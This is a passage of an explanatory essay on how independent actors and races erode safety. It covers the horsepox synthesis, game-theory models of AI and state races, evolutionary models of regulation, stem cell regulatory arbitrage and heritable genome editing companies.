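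More independent actors can also make it more likely that one finds a solution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that if one state learned how to make advanced AI pursue the aims its developers intend, and shared the method, others would probably adopt it. If twenty teams each had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding such a method, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64 per cent. Others benefit only if the successful team shares its method, whereas a dangerous release affects everyone.

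### The horsepox experiment

In 2016 the virologist David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta, in Canada, recreated horsepox, a virus that probably no longer exists in nature. It does not make people ill, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before its eradication, and hardly anyone is now immune. The only known stocks of the smallpox virus are in one American and one Russian laboratory. Critics feared that publishing the horsepox work would make it easier to bring smallpox back.

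Tonix, a pharmaceutical company in New York, paid for the project as a step towards a safer smallpox vaccine. According to Pandora Report (2024), the researchers said they also wanted to develop a virus that attacks cancer cells and to show that the synthesis could be done. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, rejects the last reason because, by that logic, anyone could create a new pandemic risk to prove that it exists.

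The team did not evade the rules. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, say that they obtained every institutional approval they needed and a legal review, and that four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objects that ordinary biosafety review is about accidents that might infect laboratory staff or their neighbours. He thinks the greatest danger here was the published information, which could affect the whole world. Evans belonged to the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research, but Inglesby says the team did not seek its approval and did not inform it until the work was complete. Noyce and Evans say they told the WHO of their research interests.

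US policy on dual-use research of concern would not have required a review either. Horsepox was not on the policy's list of pathogens, and the policy covered only research with US government funding (Lentzos 2018, *How do we control dangerous biological research?*).

Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. The publisher's dual-use committee had decided unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks. In a statement reproduced in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), the committee cited the potential for better vaccines and denied that the study gave new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus". The accompanying commentary calls that denial misleading. Inglesby adds that only one journal has to accept a paper, however many refuse it. If three journals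 each had an independent 16 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a paper, the chance that at least one would accept it would be about 40 per cent.

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether synthesizing the virus was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Lentzos quotes his illustration, in which 100 well-meaning scientists each consider the experiment, and it goes ahead unless all of them decide against it. She concludes that the rules leave such decisions to "the most extreme outlier".

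The case fits the model only partly. Nobody has counted the teams that could have made horsepox and chose not to, so the 100 scientists remain a thought experiment. Several reviewers also approved some part of the work, which makes Evans look less like an outlier, although none of them had to weigh the global risk before the work began. Noyce and Evans also had a financial interest, as they declared that they were paid consultants for Tonix and co-inventors on patent applications for synthetic poxviruses.

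Experts still disagree about whether the experiment's value was negative. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, argues that safer smallpox vaccines already existed, that there was little reason to expect horsepox to improve on them, and that the US government, the only sufficiently large buyer, did not want a new one. Noyce and Evans think the need for another vaccine is an open question, and hope the techniques will help against cancer and malaria. They also say capable scientists do not need their paper as a blueprint. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, judge that such work will stay difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some people. Koblentz makes a strong case that the vaccine was a poor reason for the experiment, but it is much harder to establish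 how much the experiment added to the risk of smallpox.

Earlier consultation might have prevented the synthesis. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had horsepox samples and, according to Inglesby, said it would have been willing to share its strain. Lentzos reports that the agency would not let the team use the samples commercially. Both accounts could be true, since a research-only sample would be of little use to a company that hoped to sell a vaccine. Noyce and Evans acknowledge that synthesis offered "commercial freedom to operate".

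The publication led the US government and DNA manufacturers to consider stricter screening of orders, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. But when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, "no one seemed to take note", Koblentz (2020) wrote in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*.

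## How rivals give up safety to stay ahead

The unilateralist's curse depends on people making separate mistakes. In a race, each side also decides how much risk to take based on what it expects a rival to do, so a government can see the danger clearly and still go ahead.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states can each race to build a powerful technology or hold back. The winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10, in whatever units their governments use to compare outcomes. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so its average gain from winning or losing is 0. If neither races, both get 0. In a catastrophe, each state would lose 1,000.

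In this example, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent if one state races and 1 per cent if both do. A lone racer gains 10 and expects to lose 5 from the risk of catastrophe (0.5 per cent of 1,000), for a net gain of 5. The state that holds back loses 10 to its rival and expects to lose another 5 from the risk, for a total of −15. If both race, each expects to lose 10. The table gives A's result first, then B's.

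| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −15, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −15 | −10, −10 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −10 by racing and −15 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way, so both end up with −10 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. A promise to hold back would not help, because each state would gain by breaking it.

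Now suppose the technology is more dangerous, with a 2 per cent risk if one state races and 2.5 per cent if both do.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −30, −10 |
| **A races** | −10, −30 | −25, −25 |

A no longer gains by racing alone, so it holds back if it expects B to. But if A expects B to race, it races too, because racing gives it −25 and holding back gives it −30. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident the other will also hold back. Here A holds back only if it thinks the chance of B racing is below two in three. The greater danger makes restraint possible, but if each state expects the other to race, both race and do worse than before.

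With these prizes, a state will start a race if that creates a risk below 1 per cent, and will join one if that adds less than one percentage point to the risk. In the second table, joining adds only half a point, so a state that regards the technology as far too dangerous to start a race over still has a reason to join one. If a second racer raised the risk from 2 to 4 per cent, neither state would race, whatever the other did.

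The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose A's advisers believe the lower figures and B's believe the higher ones. A will race whatever B does. B knows this and estimates that it would lose 30 by holding back and 25 by racing, so it races too, even though it believes the race has a 2.5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

Companies can face the same choice. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents an economic model of firms developing AI. In the model, if the risk of disaster is high compared with the profits, each firm prefers to stop only if its rivals stop. If firms cannot reliably see whether others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each carries on in the hope that another will give up first.

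The two-state game leaves out a great deal. The prize only moves from one state to the other, so racing never makes the two richer overall. Each government chooses once, so it can't retaliate later, and it can't choose to race carefully.

### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

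A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, teams don't care who wins. At 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, its rival can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to the rival. The rival will therefore cut its own safety and win if

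s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Anything higher would tempt the rival to undercut it.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. The rival could still win by cutting its safety level to just below 0.3, but winning that way would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win, which is worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5).

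Armstrong and colleagues study how the number of teams affects the danger by giving each team a random capability between zero and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. They compare teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know none. The table applies their formulas with a maximum capability of 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
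|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Only weak teams cut corners on safety then, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

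Knowledge also tends to raise the risk, because a team can tell whether cutting corners would change the result only if it knows where it stands, for example that a rival is just behind. But telling all teams each other's capabilities is sometimes safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, a maximum capability of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if the teams know each other's capabilities and 78 per cent if each knows only its own.

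These percentages should not be taken as forecasts, because the model assumes that the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Under that assumption, two equal teams that dislike each other even slightly will drop all precautions. Real projects depend partly on luck, so a team that gives up a little safety cannot be sure of gaining anything by it.

### When disclosure makes a race safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. Two states still have capabilities and choose safety levels, but a higher score now improves a state's odds instead of guaranteeing that it wins. If a state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

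1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, and 88 per cent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

When luck mostly decides the winner, giving up safety brings hardly any advantage, so both states stay careful. Races generally become more dangerous as they become more decisive.

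Revealing states' capabilities can lower or raise the risk. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because both can see that the one behind is unlikely to win, but states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. Which effect is stronger depends on m, which measures how much a lead improves the chance of winning. In one set of calculations, with an enmity of 0.9, revealing capabilities lowers the risk when m is below about 6 and raises it when m is higher. At an m of 6, a state ahead by 0.2 wins 77 per cent of the time. The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* about too much information therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

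Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while scientists are still looking for an approach that works, and to rise as they get closer to success. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments had become much more confident that a bomb was possible. If this pattern is general, the same disclosure could ease a race in its early years and intensify it near the end. That would complicate verifying that parties to an agreement comply, since inspectors may also reveal who is ahead.

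Two Cold War cases suggest that accurate information about a rival can either prevent a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. But when Americans learned from the launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, that their rival was slightly ahead, they speeded up their own programme.

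These cases fit the model, but they are a weak test of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example for each combination of gap (large or small) and information (public or private), already knowing how each had turned out. Building more missiles is also different from building them carelessly. Khrushchev's boast was false, and although states in the model may lack information, they never receive false information.

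Emery-Xu and colleagues also model accidents by the side that loses the race. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. That might be reasonable for an AI that is dangerous only once it works, but it is wrong for pathogens, since a laboratory can accidentally release a virus even if it loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both states take fewer precautions when the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care and relies partly on its rival's.

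### Safety advances that invite more risk

In the two-state game, suppose a technology carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe if one state races and 2.5 per cent if both do. At these risks, both states can hold back if they trust each other. If engineers then cut the risks to 0.5 and 1 per cent, racing becomes the better choice for each state whatever the other does. Both race, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero, when both were holding back, to 1 per cent.

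*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines this effect, known as risk compensation, in a race that unfolds over time. Two states gradually learn about a technology, each advancing by chance. At every stage, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version, or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. The powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both. A state that waits long enough will master the technology and can then deploy it safely, unless its rival ends the race first.

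In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state has a lead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries it, both states deploy it at every opportunity. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can wait. Above 20 per cent, the leader can wait as well, and both use the cautious version if the other state catches up. An advance that cut the danger from 22 to 16 per cent would therefore make the technology safer to use but the race more dangerous. These are best-case figures because they assume that the two states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour open to them.

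Safety improvements still reduce the total risk once states are already deploying the most powerful version of a technology. In the two-state game, if both states are racing at a 1 per cent risk, cutting it to 0.1 per cent reduces each state's expected loss from 10 to 1. The concern is with partial improvements to technologies that states are still avoiding. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries had so far not deployed for fear of terrible mistakes.

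In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a gap between rivals can be more dangerous than a tie, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a wider lead always allows the leader to be safer. The gap is more dangerous when enmity is high and the trailing state's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. That state may gamble on deploying early because it expects to lose if it waits. If the two were tied, it would have a reasonable hope of winning later with a safer version. When enmity is lower, or the trailing state is too far behind to win by gambling, it waits, and the gap is safer than a tie.

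Some experimental evidence supports the worry that desperate laggards will give up safety. As its title indicates, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) attributes unsafe choices to falling behind. Governments have more time and advice than players in an idealised race, and more rivals to consider, so the result may not apply to them.

These findings would be hard to turn into a policy of helping or hindering laggards, because the right choice depends on quantities that nobody can observe. Enmity is a better target, because in all three models reducing it either lowers the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

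### Where regulation helps and where it costs more than it saves

Those models assume that every racer works out its best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes instead that developers imitate whoever seems to be doing well. It uses evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study contests between animals.

Pairs of developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize, earning smaller rewards on the way. Careful developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Careless ones pay nothing and move at a higher speed s, but run a risk p of a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned.

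In a short race, the prize is much larger than the rewards along the way. For example, careless developers might be 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and face a 60 per cent risk of disaster, while a careful developer who won alone would earn an average of 100 a year. Two careful developers would tie and get 50 each. Two careless ones would finish sooner, which would raise their earnings to 75 each, but the risk of disaster would reduce that to 30. If a careless developer raced a careful one, the careless developer would take the whole prize, worth 150 a year before accounting for the risk of disaster and 60 after, and the careful one would get nothing.

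This is another prisoner's dilemma. Both rivals would rather get 50 each by being careful than 30 each by being careless, but each does better by being careless, whether the other is careful or not.

More generally, two careful developers do better than two careless ones when p is above 1 − 1/s, but carelessness keeps spreading until p is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because a careless developer wins a whole prize against a careful opponent and half a prize against a careless one, three times the half prize that a careful developer wins against another careful one. When s is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent.

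| Risk of disaster from carelessness | Better for developers as a group | What spreads | Effect of enforcing precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness | Delays benefits |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness | Makes developers better off |
| Above 78% | Care | Care | Little or none |

Between 67 and 78 per cent, a developer who knew its opponent would be careful would prefer to be careful too, as in the assurance game. Carelessness spreads anyway, because careful developers lose everything when they meet a careless one. Retaliation does not solve the problem in a short race. When Han and colleagues add developers who start carefully and then copy their opponent's last move, the result barely changes.

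In long races, by contrast, developers earn most of their income before the race ends, so careful behaviour often spreads without help. When the risk of disaster is low, caution can even spread too far, and encouraging more risk-taking gives better results in the model.

Regulators also have to choose how to intervene. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when careful developers can slow down careless rivals, for example by reporting them or refusing to share knowledge, but lose some speed themselves. If the penalty is strong enough, care prevails throughout the medium-risk zone. But punishment also discourages carelessness in the low-risk zone, where carelessness benefits developers as a group. Rewarding careful developers by helping them move faster avoids this problem in several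 of the cases studied.

Another approach is to punish only developers who voluntarily promise to be careful and then break their word (Han, 2022, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*). In simulations, this greatly reduces carelessness in the middle zone and leaves beneficial work alone in the low-risk zone. It is less clear how well it would work if the most reckless developers, or the governments that host them, refused to promise anything.

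The boundaries between the zones depend heavily on who is harmed in a disaster. Amodei has put the chance of AI going really badly at 25 per cent. In this model, if careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, a 25 per cent risk falls in the zone where carelessness is best for the developers as a group, who can lose no more than their winnings. Han and colleagues show that the zones stay the same if a disaster harms both racers, but people outside the race may have far more to lose. In this example, the careful race would be better overall if a disaster also did bystanders harm worth more than a third of the prize. For a pandemic or human extinction, that harm would be many times the value of the prize, and the zone in which regulation does more harm than good would almost vanish.

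### How well the assumptions fit real states

In most of these models, the winner gains a large prize and the loser suffers a defeat. The Cold War suggests that a lead can be brief. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union did so the following year. The United States launched its first satellite less than four months after Sputnik. If being first brings only a temporary advantage, the incentive to race is much weaker. Suppose the winner of the two-state game gains 2 instead of 10, and the loser loses 2. At the lower risks, a lone racer would then expect to lose 3, and a state that joined a race would expect to lose 10, compared with 7 if it held back. Each state would therefore hold back whatever the other did.

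Governments act on what they believe the prize is. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. A government that believes this has a reason to race even if the belief is false. Fear of a German atomic bomb influenced what Albert Einstein did, even though Germany was far from building one. He told Newsweek in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, he would have done nothing to help build the bomb.

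The assumption that speed reduces safety has better support, at least for some technologies. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces invaded, so that they could respond even if they lost contact with him. According to Stafford and colleagues, he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start an unintended war. They also report that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the US military rushed to adopt new aircraft. The United States suffered most of the harm from its own haste, which gave it a reason to be careful that it would not have had if the victims were abroad.

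Speed and safety don't always conflict, though. A general has little use for a weapon that might attack the wrong target, and customers may reject an unreliable product. A rich state could also pay for both by hiring more safety researchers without taking anyone off the main project. Emery-Xu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each state's resources are fixed, so any effort spent on safety reduces performance. Extra researchers would not help, however, if the precaution required waiting.

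The models also tend to treat rivals as alike. In the simplest, both sides are equally hostile, fear disaster equally and agree on how likely it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by letting some states care less about disaster than others. They suggest that autocracies may be less careful than democracies, and calculate that a democracy facing a careless rival will cut its own precautions in response. The calculation is sound, but it is doubtful that autocracies are less careful with technology. In a profile published by Schmidt Sciences, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says that China has achieved a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, and often leads the world on measures of safety in those fields. A civil safety record may not carry over to secret weapons programmes, but this one is a good reason not to assume that a rival is reckless because of its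 form of government. A democracy that wrongly assumed this could lower its own safety standards needlessly.

Differences in influence can make a race safer. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) applies Han's model to developers linked in networks. When everyone has the same number of connections, the results hardly change. When a few developers have many connections and most have few, carelessness becomes much less common, in both short and long races. This suggests that regulators could concentrate on a few influential companies or countries. The finding would offer little reassurance if the best-connected developer were also the most determined to win, because the model gives all developers the same prizes and risks.

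Real governments also contain people with different aims. A ministry may want to slow down while the armed forces want to speed up, and companies may lobby both. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) captures some of these divisions by modelling users, developers and regulators separately. Enforcing rules costs regulators money, and in the basic version they receive the same funding whether they enforce them or not, so they always do better by not enforcing them, however severe the official penalties for developers. Regulators can come to enforce the rules if governments reward those who catch unsafe developers, or if users know each regulator's record and avoid products from badly regulated developers.

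That problem could matter a lot in a race, because a government could agree to strict rules and then fund a regulator with no reason to enforce them. But Alalawi and colleagues don't give their regulators foreign rivals, and the other models that include states leave out regulators. *Racing to Ruin* has competing firms, but the disaster in it comes from all of them advancing a shared frontier, not from differences between their countries' laws. None of these models includes two governments that set different rules and then see how each other's companies respond.

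This evidence therefore supports the claim that rivalry can erode safety much better than the claim that inconsistent rules cause the rivalry. States with identical laws can race too, and a strict law in one state would restrain it only as long as its government was willing to fall behind.

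## How research and its products move to where rules are looser

When a country restricts a line of research, its scientists and companies can take the work to a place with looser rules, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. Other governments may loosen their own rules to attract the work, which is regulatory competition. Even if nobody moves and no other government reacts, products made under loose rules abroad can enter the strict country.

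Whether a strict law is worth having depends on the size of these effects. Suppose laboratories around the world run 100 risky experiments a year, and a new law in country A stops 20 of them. If 5 of those restart abroad, the world total falls to 85, and economists would say that a quarter of the reduction has leaked. If other countries add more than 20, the world total rises.

Safety standards in the new location matter too. If each of the 5 experiments that moved became four times as likely to cause an accident, the added risk would cancel the benefit of stopping the other 15.

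### American stem cells after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Many Americans objected to using human embryos for this research, and in August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to work on existing cell lines. Scientists could still study newer lines with other funding. The case is useful because economists have measured what happened when one country restricted a promising field and others did not, although this research did not endanger the public.

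In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how much of this research Americans would have done without the limits. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how many papers cited them each year, in the United States and elsewhere. They did the same for papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998, it seemed equally important at the time, and the policy did not apply to it. The comparison helped them separate the policy's effect from a general trend, since other countries were investing more in science and the American share was shrinking anyway.

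In a hypothetical example, American and foreign scientists each publish 100 papers a year on stem cells and 100 on RNA interference before the policy. A few years later, each group publishes 200 a year on RNA interference. Foreign scientists also publish 200 on stem cells, while Americans publish 120. American stem cell research has grown, but its output is 40 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with American research on RNA interference.

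Furman and colleagues found that American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level by this kind of measure. The shortfall was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007, and by the end of that period they could no longer distinguish output from the expected level. When they compared it with other kinds of stem cell research instead, they found a clear fall only in 2002 and 2003. They trusted that comparison less because scientists could easily switch between the two kinds of work, but the difference is a reason not to treat 35 to 40 per cent as exact.

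The richest universities recovered best. Output at the top 25 returned almost to the expected level after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its embryonic research physically separate from anything federally funded. Scientists also found partners abroad. Papers written only by Americans fell furthest, while those they wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then showed no further effect.

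The policy may not fully explain the early fall. American output was already 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, but Bush announced the policy only in August of that year, and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project usually takes six months to a year from start to publication. The 2000 election had left scientists unsure what the government would fund, and the new administration had put grant applications on hold. Uncertainty about future rules may therefore have deterred research as much as the rules did.

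A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and, by contrast, found no significant overall effect on American research. It also sorted other countries into those with flexible rules on the cells and those with constraints, which usually made the research illegal.

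| Where the scientists worked | Share of embryonic stem cell papers | Share of other stem cell papers | Share of RNA interference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constraints | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers on embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so a steep early fall in American work would barely change a total that runs to 2010. They also describe an initial lag and then a recovery.

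Their table shows a much larger gap in the countries with constraints, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan. Scientists there wrote 28 per cent of the papers on other stem cells but only 11 per cent of those on embryonic ones. Prohibitions seem to have held down research at home far more than the American funding limit did. Part of the gap may reflect public attitudes, since a society that objects to a kind of research may both pass a strict law and have few scientists who want to do it. Vakili and colleagues also had to judge how to classify countries that changed their rules.

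Much of the American embryonic stem cell research moved within the United States. Five states, including California and Massachusetts, began to fund it in 2005 and 2006, and by 2007 state governments were providing $250 million a year. California came to produce 30 per cent of American papers in the field. American embryonic stem cell scientists worked with colleagues in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in countries with restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times as often in the comparison fields. Neither study tracked whether scientists emigrated, so the evidence covers only where work happened and who collaborated.

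Other countries also appear to have seen an opportunity. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which several people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil called it a strategic field because countries such as the United States were reluctant to pursue it. They also cite research by Moon and Cho, who found that scientists in countries with flexible rules concentrated on creating new cell lines, the work that Bush's policy had targeted. This resembles the fear that a foreign government will treat one country's restraint as a chance to take the lead. But these countries were expanding their science anyway, and nobody has estimated how much of the new work would have happened without the American limits.

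The stem cell figures do not apply directly to more dangerous research. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around funding conditions most when a field is exciting, other money is available and most scientists disagree with the reason for the restriction. Stem cell research met all three criteria. Research on mirror bacteria meets few of them, because the expected benefits are small and many of the people who could make the bacteria have asked for the work to be restricted. Frontier AI attracts enormous private investment, and its developers disagree about the danger, so a national limit on it would probably send far more work abroad than a limit on mirror bacteria would.

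### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the egg or sperm that form it, in a way that the resulting child can pass on. A mistake could harm the child and later generations, none of whom agreed to the editing, though it would not endanger humanity. Companies now pursuing this kind of editing may look abroad for permission.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. He said he was trying to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and the Chinese authorities sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. According to *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*, Chinese guidelines already prohibited what he did. He therefore broke a rule at home rather than moving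 to escape it.

China was in a minority of countries that relied on guidelines rather than laws. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes a survey of 39 countries, of which 25 banned human genome editing by law. Four, including China, India and Japan, banned it through guidelines, which are harder to enforce and easier to amend. The rules in nine others were ambiguous. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports that 70 countries have laws against heritable editing. The two figures cover different sets of countries, so the difference between them does not show how many new laws governments passed after 2018.

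People can also disagree about what a vague law allows. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, a case study of South Africa, describes how people interpret or misinterpret legal texts in ways that advance their political positions.

Attempts at a common international standard have produced only advice. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* says that scientists including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang called for a moratorium after He Jiankui's announcement. A World Health Organization committee said in 2019 that going ahead would be irresponsible, but did not recommend a moratorium. In 2021 the organisation published a governance framework and proposed to review its progress after three years. According to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, no assessment had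 appeared by the end of 2025, and global governance remained fragmented and largely voluntary.

For some years, technical problems discouraged most people from trying to start pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place or remove an entire chromosome. It can also edit some cells of an embryo and miss others, and doctors can safely test only a few cells before a pregnancy begins, so an embryo that passes the test may still carry serious errors. A newer method called base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. Hunt reports that two recent studies used it on human embryos with much greater precision, although scientists warn that significant obstacles remain. As these obstacles shrink, preventing such pregnancies depends more on the law.

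In the United States, that law is a passage of about 100 words that Congress has attached to its spending bills every year for roughly a decade. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, from considering any proposal for a clinical study of edited embryos. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes several new companies that hope to develop embryo editing. These companies can wait, try to persuade Congress to drop the ban, or work in another country.

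Cathy Tie, chief executive of the New York company Origin Genomics, hopes to gather enough safety data to change the minds of Congress and foreign regulators, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The company has said it will operate only in the United States. Business Standard (2025), citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company, had raised about $30 million and was exploring places such as the United Arab Emirates, where the law permits this kind of research. Preventive says it will not begin human trials until it has established that the method is safe.

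Others have spoken more openly about moving their work abroad. Undark reports that Chase Denecke, a co-founder of Bootstrap Bio, suggested his company might test gene editing on adults in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras known for its loose regulation of clinical studies. At a meeting in California in 2025, Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, raised the idea of implanting edited embryos in a foreign country and thought a well-funded team could probably do it in 12 to 24 months. A month earlier, three professional societies for gene and cell therapy had estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade".

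These are plans and remarks, and neither Undark nor NPR reports that any of the companies has started a pregnancy. Tie's previous company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, but she blamed a conflict between its founders, not the law. Besides a permissive jurisdiction, such a company needs skilled embryologists, a fertility clinic and parents willing to travel for an unproven procedure.

There may be too few patients to support a business. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already use IVF, test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing would help most when every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen such births occur in the United States each year. Even at $1 million per birth, annual revenue would be less than $12 million, well under half of what Preventive has raised. There are more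 such couples elsewhere, perhaps 200 in India for one blood disorder and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease, but many could not pay much.

A company that needs more customers would have a reason to offer editing to couples who could have a healthy child without it, or to promise taller or cleverer children. Berry told his audience that enhancement was the only real use for the technology. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, suspects that the new companies really aim to enhance babies. Tie denies this, and many experts doubt that editing could do much for traits such as intelligence, which depend on many genes. But parents might pay for an enhancement even if it does not work.

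The legal scholar R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loose. Parents could fly out, begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo and come home. Their own country's ban would not have prevented the edit, and no later change in the law could remove it from the child's descendants. A single clinic could serve parents from every country with a ban, so the number of countries that prohibit the procedure matters less than whether anyone in the remaining countries is able and willing to offer it.

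### The contest for early clinical trials

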